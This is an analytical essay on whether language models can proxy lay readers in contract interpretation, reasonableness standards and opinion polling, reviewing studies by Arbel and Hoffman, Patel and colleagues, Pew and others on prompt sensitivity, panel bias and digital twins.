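In 2023 Arbel and Hoffman tried the method on seven litigated contracts, mostly with GPT-4 and Claude 2. The case closest to the proxy claim is *C & J Fertilizer v. Allied Mutual*, which involved a burglary policy that paid only if the burglar's force left visible marks made by tools, explosives, electricity or chemicals. A burglar emptied a fertilizer warehouse and left only tyre tracks in the mud. The Iowa Supreme Court ruled for the policyholder, reasoning that nobody would have expected such a limit. Arbel and Hoffman asked GPT-4 what most policyholders would expect, and it predicted that they would expect to have to show some evidence of forced entry. The court relied on its own common sense and GPT-4 on its training, so we can't tell which was right without a survey of policyholders.

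In *Famiglio v. Famiglio*, a prenuptial agreement tied a wife's payment to the length of the marriage when "a" divorce petition was filed. She filed after seven years, dropped the case, and filed again after ten. The second date was worth $1.5 million more to her. A Florida court chose the first filing, and GPT-4 favoured the second. To show how close the call was, Arbel and Hoffman examined an older model, davinci-003, and found that after it wrote "The", the word "second" was more probable than "first". They warn against taking these figures literally, since an answer that begins "The first filing" could go on to say that the first filing doesn't control.

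Arbel and Hoffman tested different wordings of a question about *Ellington v. EMI*. Under a 1961 contract, Duke Ellington and EMI split foreign royalties after deducting the fees of intermediaries abroad. EMI later used its own affiliates as intermediaries and deducted their fees as well. New York's highest court held that "any other affiliate" clearly meant only affiliates that existed in 1961. Arbel and Hoffman had GPT-4 write 20 versions of the question and ran each version ten times, at a temperature of 1, on three models. The most common answer was that the phrase included later affiliates, although Llama 2's answers favored the court's reading somewhat more.

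That makes 200 answers per model, but they carry less information than 200 separate wordings would. Suppose a researcher uses $k$ wordings and runs each $m$ times. Let $\mu$ be the average share of yes answers over all the wordings the researcher might have used, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of that share from one wording to the next. The variance of the overall result is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{\mu(1-\mu)-\sigma^2}{km}$$

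If $\mu$ is 0.5 and $\sigma$ is 0.3, 20 wordings with ten runs each give a standard error of about 0.073. Running each wording a thousand times would reduce it only to 0.067, while doubling the number of wordings would reduce it to 0.051. For someone who suspects that wording matters, adding wordings is therefore a better use of effort than adding runs.

### Two thousand wordings

In *Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), Jonathan Choi tested 2,000 paraphrases of each of five scenarios. He measured the relative probability of each side, which is its share of the total probability the model gave to the two sides. This is more informative than counting how often the answer flips, because a model can flip constantly while moving only between 49 and 51 per cent, or never flip while moving between 55 and 95 per cent.

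*Not ready for the bench* (2025) reports that Choi found the models unreliable when the prompt varied, and that the pattern depended on the model, how developers had trained it, and how he processed the output. With 2,000 wordings, the standard error of the average is below one percentage point even if $\sigma$ is 0.3. But a judge who types a single question into a chatbot gets one wording's result, which may be far from that average.

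Waldon and colleagues deliberately searched for rewordings of Newsom's questions about landscaping and physical restraint that would reverse the answer. They found that extremely subtle changes, of a kind a judge might make without noticing, could do this, a danger they call "prejudiced prompting". Their method shows that such wordings exist, but not how often a judge would use one by accident. Choi's large set of paraphrases is better suited to that question. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* reports that Carissa Chen, a law student, tested whether popular models could pass as an "ordinary reader" and argued that they are less stable than many people assume.

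A model's answer can change even when the wording of the prompt stays the same. Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme repeated identical prompts in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* and got different answers. Even at a temperature of zero, small rounding differences on a provider's computers can change the answer when two options are almost equally likely.

### How much instability the proxy claim can tolerate

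If rewording a question changes the model's answers but not people's, the change is noise, and it limits how closely the model's answers can track people's. Suppose half of the variation in a model's measure, across many questions and wordings, comes from the wording. Then the correlation between the model's answer to one randomly chosen wording and the human share cannot exceed $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71, even if the model's average over all wordings predicts the human share perfectly. Stability is therefore necessary for close tracking but not sufficient, since the insurance models that answered "covered" to every claim were stable without tracking human judgment.

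The requirement is less strict than critics sometimes imply, though. If a rewording raises the model's probability of "yes" by ten points on every question, the ranking of the questions stays the same, and a researcher with survey data can correct for the shift. Lawsuits also tend to concern close questions, where flips are expected. If people split 51 to 49, a tiny disturbance will flip even an excellent proxy's answer. Flips are most damaging on questions where most people agree.

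Newer models may also give steadier answers. In the American Arbitration Association's *How AI Is Changing Contract Law with Dave Hoffman*, Hoffman describes his 2023 and 2024 work as "so many generations ago". GPT-5 with reasoning was relatively steady in Petersen and colleagues' insurance comparison.

### People are sensitive to wording too

Pollsters have long known that people are more willing to say a government should "not allow" something than that it should "forbid" it. The experiment on "or" by Jasbi and colleagues showed that the number of answer options also affects responses. So a model whose answers never changed with wording would be more consistent than the people it is supposed to represent.

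A fair test would give people and the model the same wordings. Researchers could randomly divide 2,000 people among 20 versions of the *Ellington* question, showing each person only one. With 100 people per version, sampling error alone would make the human shares vary with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. Researchers would have to subtract this error before comparing the human spread with the model's. They should also compare the direction of the shifts. If the versions that raise the human share for "yes" also raise the model's probability, the model's sensitivity to wording is part of what makes it a good proxy. The test would also expose paraphrases that change the question, a risk when a program writes 2,000 of them.

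The right comparison depends on the claim, however. To support the proxy claim, a model's answers have to shift with rewording roughly as lay readers' answers do. Arbel and Hoffman argue instead that a model is better than what courts have now, so the model should be compared with judges. One could give judges differently slanted briefs, or different dictionaries, and see how often their readings change. A model might be less stable than a survey of 2,000 people but still more stable than a single judge using dictionaries.

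### Searching for a favourable prompt

Lawyers have a reason to look for the wording that helps their client, and the search is quick. Suppose 90 per cent of reasonable wordings give the answer a party wants when most people agree with that party, and 10 per cent do when most people disagree. If the wording was fixed beforehand and the answer favours the party, a judge who started with even odds should put the chance that most people agree at 90 per cent. Now suppose the party's lawyer tries 20 wordings, whose results are independent, and shows the judge only the most favourable result. Even when most people disagree, the chance that at least one wording gives the desired answer is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88 per cent. The judge should then raise the chance that most people agree only from 50 to about 53 per cent.

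If a lawyer tries twenty prompts and submits the one with the most favourable answer, publishing that prompt doesn't show the judge the other nineteen. Arbel and Hoffman make the same complaint about dictionaries, since nobody sees the ones a court passed over. The other side can run its own search, but then the judge will often have two answers, each favouring the side that submitted it, and no reason to prefer either. A judge can also select prompts this way without meaning to, if she rewords a question after a strange answer and stops when she gets one that matches her own intuition.

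Dasha Pruss and Jessie Allen object that choosing a prompt is itself discretionary, so judges regain some of the room to follow private preferences that relying on ordinary meaning was supposed to remove.

In reply, Arbel and Hoffman recommend that a judge have the model write competing prompts, look at the general trend of the answers, and report how they varied. This makes it much harder to exploit one odd wording. But the trend depends on which wordings are included, and paraphrases can inherit a slant from the original question. The question they print for the *Ellington* test is whether the phrase "naturally" includes only existing affiliates or "potentially" encompasses later ones. It is easier for a phrase to potentially include something than to naturally exclude it. If the 20 versions kept that contrast, averaging over them preserved the tilt towards the models' answer.

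Researchers can cancel some biases by balancing their questions, for example by asking as many in which "yes" favours the insurer as in which it favours the policyholder. *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (2026) gives a reason to do this separately for each model. It tested 14 models on tasks such as detecting toxic text and judging grammar, and framing affected the answers of all of them. Llama models tended to agree with the statement in the prompt, while OpenAI's GPT models tended to reject it. None of the tasks was legal, but a lawyer who knew of such a pattern could exploit it by choosing the model and the framing together.

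Another reply is to choose the method before anyone knows whom it will help. Hoffman's *Contract MadLibs* proposes a "choice of model" clause, in which the parties name the model whose reading will carry weight if the contract doesn't address some point. They could also test the draft on that model before signing, and add a term if they disliked its prediction. Naming the model in advance would prevent either side from picking a favorable one later. But the parties can't foresee every dispute, so they can't settle the wording of every question in advance, and they would also need to agree on a template for prompts or a neutral person to write them. The named model might also no longer be available when a dispute arises. Pruss and Allen's objection would still apply to whoever wrote the template, but that person would not know which side would benefit.

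Fixing a prompt in advance makes the procedure fair to both parties, but it doesn't make the answer informative. A coin toss agreed on in advance would also be fair, but it would provide no information about the dispute.

### Whether the method measures meaning

Grimmelmann and colleagues identify two problems that advocates of the method have to solve. They call the first a reliability gap, because nobody has shown that the results are consistent enough to trust. They compare the experiments to a consumer survey with one respondent and an interviewer who makes up the questions on the spot. The second, an epistemic gap, concerns validity. A large and rigorous survey asking breakfast-cereal consumers for the sun's surface temperature would produce a stable estimate, but it would measure only what those consumers believe the temperature to be.

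To assess the reliability gap, they re-examined the advocates' examples. In *Famiglio*, the results were unstable when they changed the model or the prompt. In *Snell*, the instability came from randomness in the model's output, and in the Katrina case it came from the details of how to implement the measurement. They report that small changes like these often would have altered the outcome of a case. They also observe that trying to close one gap can widen the other. Reading exact word probabilities, as Arbel and Hoffman did in *Famiglio*, makes a result easier to reproduce but does not explain why those probabilities should measure what the words mean.

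The Katrina example also has this second problem. Arbel and Hoffman used models that turn a text into a long list of numbers, and measured how close the flood exclusion was to phrases such as "heavy rainfall". They averaged over ten models because individual results were fragile. But the exclusion was also closer to "fire" than to "tears of joy", presumably because people insure against fire. Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge that it would be misleading to conclude that the clause excludes fire damage. The method measures how related two phrases are, and a clause can be closely related to something it doesn't cover. Averaging over more models would make the result steadier but wouldn't change what it measures.

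Critics told Arbel and Hoffman that no experiment could show whether such methods give correct results, since there is no accessible record of what a legal text truly means. In response, as Hoffman describes in *Contract MadLibs*, they took three real agreements, hid one negotiated term in each, and wrote a dispute that the term would have settled. Readers picked the missing term from four options. About 465 lay readers were right roughly half the time, while a panel of leading models was right 88 per cent of the time. The models still scored 68 per cent without the contract, so knowing what such deals usually say accounted for much of their success. When Arbel and Hoffman redrafted the contracts to favour the other side, the models' score fell to 60 per cent, which indicates that they were also using the text.

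This is good evidence that models can recover what the parties wrote, at least when the rest of the contract contains clues to it. It is also a problem for anyone who wants to use the same models as stand-ins for lay readers. If the models pick the hidden term 88 per cent of the time and lay readers 50 per cent, then a randomly chosen lay reader can agree with a model at most about 62 per cent of the time. Even that would require the model to be right whenever the reader was, and every model error to match a reader's error. The models might still pick the most popular lay answer, but they would be a poor guide to how many people chose it.

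Practising lawyers mostly did better than lay readers, but on a bottle supply contract 37.5 per cent of lawyers found the hidden term, compared with 61.6 per cent of lay readers. The lawyers who missed it tended to choose what they thought was the industry's usual rule, which these parties had not adopted.

The models made a similar mistake in a larger test of 119 commercial contracts. They averaged 87 per cent accuracy, but all six missed the same five contracts, each of which reversed a market default. Arbel and Hoffman had earlier advised judges to check one model's answer against another's, but Hoffman now warns against treating a panel of models as independent verification.

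## Judgments of what is reasonable

Many lawsuits depend on whether someone behaved reasonably, a question no text settles. A grocer who leaves a spill on the floor is liable for a customer's fall if reasonable care would have meant cleaning it up sooner, but the law sets no time limit. A fixed limit would be too strict for some shops and too lax for others, so a judge or jury applies a flexible standard to the circumstances. Similar standards govern how long a contract offer stays open, how long a defendant can wait for trial, and what a lawyer may charge.

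In *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, Tobia (2018) asked separate groups of people for the average, ideal or legally reasonable amount of 13 quantities, such as the wait before a criminal trial. On average, they put the typical wait at 17 weeks, the ideal wait at 7 and the legally reasonable wait at about 10. The reasonable amount lay between the other two for 11 of the 13. Tobia concludes that people's idea of the reasonable mixes what is common with what is good. In a later essay, *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, Tobia (2026) interprets more recent experiments the same way.

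These questions have no correct answer to score against. Someone who says 6 weeks and someone who says 14 may both understand the question but weigh custom and fairness differently. The human benchmark is therefore the whole distribution of answers. If a defendant waited 12 weeks, a court interested in lay opinion would want to know what share of people think that is too long.

### Twenty-five quantities, 500 people and 26 models

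Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, 2026) asked 500 people on Prolific Tobia's 13 questions and 12 new ones. About half said what amount was reasonable, and the rest said what amount was ideal. The researchers collected the ideal amounts to see whether models that differ from people lean towards the ideal or away from it.

The 26 models, all released in 2024 or 2025, came from six companies and included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3. Each model answered every "reasonable" question 20 times at a temperature of 1, for a total of 520 answers per question before the researchers removed outliers and unusable replies. The researchers told the models to give a number without any reasoning. They asked both people and models to imagine making the judgments in a legal setting.

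| Quantity | Human median | Model median | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days the government can detain an immigrant before removal | 10 | 90 | 0.94 |
| Weeks before a criminal trial | 6 | 12 | 0.79 |
| Months of a non-compete restriction | 6 | 12 | 0.78 |
| Minutes for a traffic stop | 12 | 15 | 0.66 |
| Weeks of GPS tracking without a warrant | 1 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Likelihood that a polluter will pollute again | 50% | 30% | 0.29 |
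| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% | 0.17 |

The last column is the Brunner-Munzel statistic. It is the probability that a randomly chosen model answer is higher than a randomly chosen human one, with ties counting as half:

$$p = P(M>H) + \tfrac12 P(M=H)$$

Suppose three people say the government can reasonably detain an immigrant for 7, 10 and 90 days, and three model answers are 30, 90 and 180. The model's answer is higher in seven of the nine possible pairings and equal in one. Counting the tie as half, $p$ is 7.5/9, or 0.83. In the study, $p$ was 0.94, so the model's answer was higher than the person's in about 94 per cent of pairings.

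If neither group tends to answer higher, $p$ is 0.5. The statistic ignores the size of the gap, so it would be 1 if every person said 10 days and every model said 11. It also reflects little of the disagreement among people, since a program that always gave the human median would score about 0.5 however much their answers varied.

Patel and colleagues therefore ran two other tests. The Brown-Forsythe test compares spread, measured by how far answers typically fall from their own group's median. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares individual answers to one question at a time. This is a much better use of the test than Engel and McAdams's, which applied it to percentages for whole objects. For detention, the shares of people and models answering below a single cut-off differed by as much as 78 percentage points.

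### Significant differences and large ones

After correction for the number of questions, people's and models' answers differed significantly in spread on 20 of the 25 questions, in overall distribution on 23, and in the tendency to be higher or lower on 19. They differed significantly in all three ways on 16 questions. Only the questions about construction delays and a co-worker's inappropriate comments showed no significant difference on any of the three.

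Large differences were much rarer. Patel and colleagues treat a $p$ of at least 0.80 or at most 0.20 as extreme, and only four questions met that threshold: detention, a charity's legal fees, safety spending, and the gap between a used car's odometer reading and its true mileage. The first three of these and the question on non-compete agreements had a Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap of at least 50 points. The question on trial delays fell just short of both thresholds, although the models' median was twice the human one.

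The sizes are a better guide than the significance counts, because the tests treat 20 answers from one model as 20 separate observations. If half of the variation in the answers comes from differences between models, 520 answers carry about as much information as 50 independent ones ($520/(1+19\times0.5)$). Even on construction delays, which passed all three tests, half of the human answers fell within 2 weeks of their median, and half of the model answers within half a week of theirs.

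Patel and colleagues conclude that the models generally track human judgments and that the typical model answer is never wildly different from the human one. That is hard to reconcile with the detention question, where the typical model answer was 90 days and the human one was 10. They also doubt that models could have found the answers in their training data, as they could find the minimum age for a senator, but for some questions they probably could. US immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final order, and many states require landlords to give 24 hours' notice before entering, which is what nearly all the models answered. A model that recalls the legal figure answers sensibly when asked what is legally reasonable, but it is a poor stand-in for people who have never heard of that figure.

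### Answers that cluster

Patel and colleagues measure spread by the median absolute deviation, the distance from the median within which half the answers fall. They report it for 22 questions. The models' answers were less spread out than people's on 13 questions, equally spread out on four and more spread out on five.

On some questions, the model answers varied far less than people's. When the question was what a city can charge for a permit to demonstrate in a park, at least half of the model answers were exactly $50, while half of the people gave answers $75 or more from the human median. For the length of a traffic stop, at least half of the model answers were exactly 15 minutes. Patel and colleagues describe this as treating a standard like a rule. A chatbot user who kept asking would usually get the same number and might reasonably conclude that the matter was settled.

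Model answers can match people's in spread but not in level, or in level but not in spread. On trial delays, the two groups were equally spread, with half of the answers in each within 4 weeks of that group's median, but the models' median was twice as high. On the number of loud events a year at a football field near a quiet neighbourhood, neither group tended to answer higher ($p = 0.52$), but half of the people's answers were within 5 events of their median, while half of the models' answers were within 2 of theirs.

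### A lean towards government and companies

The models allowed longer detention, traffic stops, waits for trial and GPS tracking than people did. (The paper gives the GPS medians in days, but the question asked for weeks.) They also allowed longer non-compete restrictions and expected carmakers to spend less on safety. Patel and colleagues think the answers favour government and, more tentatively, corporations, but caution that they didn't design the questions to detect this.

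Other answers point the opposite way. The models gave lower figures than people did for what a city could reasonably charge for a demonstration permit, how much a builder could add to a $10,000 contract, and how many data breaches were acceptable at a technology company. The pollution question is also ambiguous. The models' answer was more lenient towards polluters than people's if 30 per cent is a forecast, but stricter if it is the highest risk of a repeat that one should accept.

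Another possible explanation is that the models' answers lean towards usual practice. On eight of the questions taken from Tobia's study, the models answered significantly higher or lower than people. On six of those eight, their answers were shifted towards what Tobia's participants had considered average and away from what they had considered ideal. Governments and companies set much of the usual practice, so a model whose answers reflected it would seem sympathetic to them. This evidence is only suggestive, because at least six out of eight would shift that way by chance about one time in seven. Patel and colleagues' own survey of ideals could test the explanation, but their three tests use only the "reasonable" answers.

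### Repeating three experiments with personas

Arbel and Hoffman had argued for using models on contracts. Arbel (2025) then turned to reasonableness in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, repeating three published experiments with models instead of people and collecting nearly 10,000 judgments. The models were GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Grok 4 Fast, Kimi K2, Qwen 3 Max and Mistral Medium, although the negligence experiment used only seven of them.

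Each model answered as a series of invented personas. One was Mary Alvarez, a 61-year-old Hispanic woman with a high school education, a comfortable income, Democratic leanings and an IQ of 102. Arbel presented every scenario in a new session so that a model could not adjust one answer to fit another. Arbel also ran each experiment without personas.

In the negligence experiment, Jaeger (2021) described accidents that a precaution would have prevented. He varied whether 90 or 10 per cent of people took the precaution, and whether it was worth its cost. Legal textbooks emphasise cost, but the judgments of Jaeger's 99 participants depended mainly on how many people took the precaution. The second experiment, by Roseanna Sommers, concerned a shopper who buys something he doesn't want in order to earn reward points. The clerk lies either about what the item is or about whether it earns points.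 Participants thought the lie about points mattered more to the shopper, but they thought he had consented more fully when the clerk told that lie.

| Change in the scenario | Rating | Effect on people | Effect on models with personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% take the precaution, not 10% | Negligence (21-point scale) | +4.98 | +9.71 |
| Precaution is worth its cost | Negligence (21-point scale) | +1.11 | +4.41 |
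| Lie is about the points, not the item | How much the lie mattered (1 to 7) | +0.85 | +1.40 |
| Lie is about the points, not the item | Consent (1 to 7) | +1.04 | +0.35 |

All four effects have the same sign for people and models. In the negligence experiment, every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro also gave more weight to common practice than to cost. In the consent experiment, seven of the eight models reproduced the odd result that the lie about points undermined consent less.

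The effect sizes match much less well. The human effect of cost was too small to distinguish from zero, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.35 to 2.56, and the models' effect is well outside that interval. The models' effect may still reflect a real one in people, since Jaeger found in later experiments that cost influences lay judgments to a degree.

For consent, the averages matter more than the effects. When the lie was about points, people leaned towards saying that the shopper had consented, with an average rating of 4.72, above the midpoint of the scale. The models leaned firmly against, with an average of 2.42. Changing the lie moved the models' ratings in the right direction, but anyone who asked the models only about this case would have misjudged lay opinion.

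Fresh sessions keep a model from comparing the two versions of a scenario, but they don't remove what it learned in training. All three original studies appeared years before these models, so their findings may have been in the training data. A model that had learned Jaeger's finding could give a higher rating when told that 90 per cent of people take a precaution, even if it couldn't predict lay judgments in general.

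### Laypeople or lawyers?

The third experiment came from Furth-Matzkin and Sommers's *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine-Print Fraud*. A seller promises no fees, but the consumer signs, without reading it, a contract that allows a $2.99 charge with every payment. Respondents rated how far the consumer had consented to the fee, how fair it was, and how likely a court was to enforce it. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers found that laypeople were more inclined than legally trained respondents to see consent and to expect enforcement.

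All eight models rated enforcement highest, consent in the middle and fairness lowest. Both the laypeople and the legally trained respondents did the same, so the order doesn't show which group's views the models resemble more. Arbel measured how far each model's three average ratings were from those of each group. Five models were nearer to the laypeople, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium were nearer to the legally trained. If each model were equally likely to be nearer to either group, five or more of the eight would be nearer to the laypeople about 36 per cent of the time.

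The pattern also depends on the question. The models were close to laypeople on enforcement, about evenly split on consent, and closer to lawyers on fairness. Personas moved six of the eight models modestly nearer to laypeople. Arbel's conclusion that the models sound more like consumers than like law graduates is therefore reasonable for the enforcement ratings but not for the fairness ratings.

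Arbel also reports that 23 of the 24 model averages fell within one standard deviation of the lay average. This criterion is easy to meet. If the standard deviation were 1.8 points, a model average could fall anywhere in a 3.6-point range on a scale from 1 to 7.

### Four kinds of match

A claim that models "track" people can mean that a change in the facts shifts both sets of answers in the same direction, that both rank several conditions in the same order, that their average answers are equal, or that their answers vary equally widely. None of these guarantees the rest, except that direction and order are equivalent when there are only two conditions.

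| Kind of match | Patel and colleagues | Arbel |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of an effect | Not tested | Supported in the negligence and consent experiments |
| Ordering of conditions | Not tested | Supported for negligence and hidden fees, with one model failing on negligence |
| Average level | Mixed: close on some questions, nine times too high on detention | Poor for consent to the shop purchase, mixed for hidden fees |
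| Spread | Poor: usually too narrow, sometimes too wide | Not established |

The two studies test mostly different things, so neither can make up for what the other leaves out. Patel and colleagues never varied a scenario, and their questions use units as different as dollars and weeks, so ranking the answers across questions would be meaningless. Arbel compared averages and effects, and gave the models personas partly to add variety. When the models rated how much the lie about points mattered, personas cut the share of ratings at the top of the scale from about 73 per cent to 42 per cent, but Arbel did not establish that the wider spread matched the spread among people.

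### Why a panel of models is not a sample of people

A random sample of people works because each respondent is drawn from the group whose opinion is in question, so the sample's average approaches the group's as the sample grows. Adding more models to a panel only brings its average closer to that of the models companies release. Patel and colleagues' panel had six versions of Claude and two of Grok, so Anthropic's training choices counted three times as much as xAI's, a weighting unrelated to the American public.

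Models also tend to share errors, which limits what a larger panel can add. If each model's error has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and any two models' errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the error of the average of $k$ models has a variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, averaging 26 models reduces the typical error by only 28 per cent, and averaging a million would reduce it by 29 per cent. If the errors were independent, averaging 26 models would reduce it by 80 per cent.

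Models in a panel, like repeated runs of one model, also disagree for different reasons than people do. On detention, half of the people's answers were within 8 days of their median, while half of the models' answers were within 60 days of theirs. Different models may have recalled different legal time limits. A panel's spread could therefore match the public's on one question but not on another.

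A panel of model answers can match the average human answer and still miss a minority view. Suppose that 70 of 100 people think a traffic stop can reasonably last up to 10 minutes, and the other 30 would allow 25. Their average is 14.5 minutes, so a panel whose every answer is 15 would be only half a minute off. But 30 per cent of these people would find a 20-minute stop acceptable, while the panel's answers would imply that nobody does. Arbel expects something like this because models tend to reproduce common patterns over rare ones, and warns that they may leave out the views of minority groups. Patel and colleagues found that the models' answers were slightly closer to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents.

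Researchers could ask a model what percentage of people would accept a 20-minute stop, instead of asking for its own limit. Neither reasonableness study tried this, but GPT-4 did better when it stated percentages in Meister and colleagues' opinion surveys.

### Checking a judge's assumptions

In *Leonard v. PepsiCo*, a television advertisement showed a fighter jet for seven million Pepsi points, and a customer tried to claim it. Judge Kimba Wood dismissed the case because no reasonable person would have taken the advertisement as an offer. Arbel asks how she could know what the advertisement's target audience of teenagers had thought. He proposes that judges consult models in such cases much as they consult dictionaries, to check their own assumptions. As in his proposal with Hoffman, the judge would still decide the case and would disclose the details of the query, which here include the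 personas. In high-stakes cases, a survey or focus group should confirm the result.

Arbel thinks the method suits questions that depend on lay opinion, such as whether a label misleads ordinary consumers. Public opinion doesn't settle what is reasonable where the law weighs costs or protects rights. He argues that a model would still be useful in those cases, because a judge who departs from lay opinion would have to say so. Grimmelmann and colleagues answer that fluent output does not by itself make an interpretation legitimate, and that advocates have yet to explain what would.

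The *Pepsi* example requires model answers to match human judgments in the ways for which the evidence is weakest. A ruling that no reasonable person could think otherwise is a claim about uncommon views, which is where clustered model answers mislead most. Even if every model called the advertisement a joke, a sizeable minority of teenagers might still have taken it seriously. Arbel imagines a judge citing GPT-4's estimate that 68 per cent of teenagers would see the advertisement as an offer. But he concedes that models are better at identifying what matters to people than at measuring how much it matters, and that they become less reliable as the simulated group gets narrower. None of his three experiments compared models with teenagers.

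If a model's answer contradicts the judge's intuition, the disagreement is a reason to doubt that intuition and perhaps to order a survey, but the consent ratings show that it isn't evidence that the model is right. Agreement adds little when the answer and the intuition may both leave out the same minority.

Arbel also suggests that a regulator could use personas to compare two versions of a label before paying for consumer research. The personas would only have to get the direction of an effect right, which is what his replications support best. The regulator would still have to test at least some labels on people to check the direction, because none of the three experiments was about labelling.

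## Opinion polls and digital twins

Arbel's personas were a small silicon sample, a method that comes from research on voting. Argyle and colleagues (2023) wrote descriptions of thousands of participants in the American National Election Studies, an academic survey of voters, and had GPT-3 predict how each of them voted. The predictions matched people's reported votes 90 per cent of the time, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (2026). *Synthetic respondents*, an overview of such studies, reports that the predictions correlated with the survey's vote shares at 0.90 to 0.94 over three elections, but that the method failed for independents.

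That failure suggests that much of the accuracy came from descriptions that mentioned the person's party, since most Americans who identify with a party vote for its candidate. In *Synthetic replacements for human survey data*, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo the harder task of adopting personas and reporting feelings towards various social and political groups. Its answers varied far less than those of real respondents, and the same prompt gave different results over three months.

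### Pew's test

Pew Research Center, a US organisation that surveys the public, tested the method in September 2026 using digital twins (Smith and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*). A digital twin is a model prompted with one real person's data to predict that person's answers. The Pew team gave the models profile information and compared the resulting synthetic surveys with high-quality opinion polls.

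Pew's synthetic surveys estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. In the chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Pew adds that the digital twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to portray some responses as nearly universal. Other chapters cover timely questions, factual knowledge, and how results vary between AI models.

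Researchers without a polling business have found problems similar to those Pew found, which matters because a sceptical reader might discount a negative result from Pew. Its reputation rests on interviewing people, and two days earlier Claudia Deane (2026) had written in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* that "real people, not machines, answer our surveys".

In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) prompted three leading models with personas and compared their answers with ten surveys from the United States and Canada, on topics from health to crime. The models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than the survey's average answer applied to every group. The models were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

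The survey average is a demanding baseline, because nobody knows it without running the survey. A model can also do worse than this baseline while getting the direction of a difference right. Suppose 60 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of another, equally large group agree with a statement. Predicting the average of 55 per cent for both groups is off by 5 points each time. A model that predicts 70 and 40 per cent is right that the first group agrees more, but it is off by 10 points each time. Ratto's other findings weaken this defence, since the models rarely matched the survey on which groups differed most. Depending on the topic, the models either exaggerated or compressed the differences between groups.

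### How differences between groups grow or vanish

Exaggeration and compression can have the same cause. Suppose that 70 per cent of Republicans and 40 per cent of Democrats support a policy, and that a model has learned both figures exactly. If each twin gives the most likely answer for its party, all the Republican twins will support the policy and none of the Democratic ones will, so the gap between the parties grows from 30 points to 100. With equal numbers in each party, overall support among the twins is 50 per cent, quite close to the true 55.

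Now suppose the true figures are 70 and 60 per cent. Every twin supports the policy, so the gap disappears and support appears to be 100 per cent instead of 65. This may partly explain Pew's near-unanimous answers and Ratto's mixed pattern. A researcher can avoid the problem by averaging the twins' probabilities instead of counting their most likely answers, but only if the probabilities are about right. GPT-4's were much too extreme in the opinion surveys that Meister and colleagues used.

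A synthetic poll can get the overall figure nearly right while being badly wrong about some groups. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* describes an experiment in which the synthetic respondents' approval of President Trump was about four points off the real survey. The errors averaged roughly 15 points among Black and Hispanic respondents and reached 30 for small subgroups. Sampling error in the human survey could account for some of the 30-point error, since a subgroup of 50 people has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, but an average error of 15 points is harder to explain by sampling error.

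This matters in court whenever the relevant speakers are a narrow group, such as Alabama landscapers, because the model's errors about other people can't then offset its errors about that group.

### Nineteen studies of people and their twins

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, compared digital twins with the people they were built from. They used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which more than 2,000 Americans each spent over two hours answering about 500 questions on their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. To build each twin, they gave GPT-4.1 all of that person's answers, about 128,000 characters. They then asked both the person and the twin new questions.

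Across 19 studies, the researchers measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. They preregistered the studies, which means they recorded their plans in advance. Many of the studies were new or unpublished, so their results were less likely to be in the model's training data.

They measured accuracy as

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|t_i-h_i|}{R}$$

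where $h_i$ is a person's answer, $t_i$ is the twin's, and $R$ is the distance between the ends of the answer scale. An average miss of one point on a scale from 0 to 10 gives an accuracy of 0.9. Across the outcomes, the twins' average accuracy was 0.748. But the average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was only 0.197.

The earlier paper that introduced Twin-2K-500 reported that the twins predicted people's answers to held-back questions with 72 per cent accuracy. When people answered some questions twice, their two sets of answers matched with 81.7 per cent accuracy. Dividing 72 by 81.7 gives 88 per cent, which makes the twins sound nearly as good at predicting people's answers as people are at repeating them.

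This ratio is high even for random guessing. In the 19 studies, answers drawn at random from the scale had an accuracy of 0.629, which is 77 per cent of people's consistency of 0.817. (This comparison is only approximate, because the questions people repeated were not the ones in the 19 studies.) If we start from random guessing instead of zero, the twins covered $(0.748-0.629)/(0.817-0.629)$, or about 63 per cent, of the distance to people's consistency.

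Even that may overstate how well the twins perform, since random answers are easy to beat. If people's answers were spread evenly over a scale, a program that always chose the midpoint would have an accuracy of 0.75.

### High accuracy with a low correlation

Suppose five people answer a question on a scale from 0 to 10, and three programs try to predict their answers.

| Person | Own answer | Program X | Program Y | Program Z |
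|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Ben | 6 | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| Cara | 7 | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| Dev | 8 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Eve | 9 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| Average | 7 | 7.2 | 3 | 7 |
| Accuracy | | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Correlation | | 0.19 | 1 | undefined |

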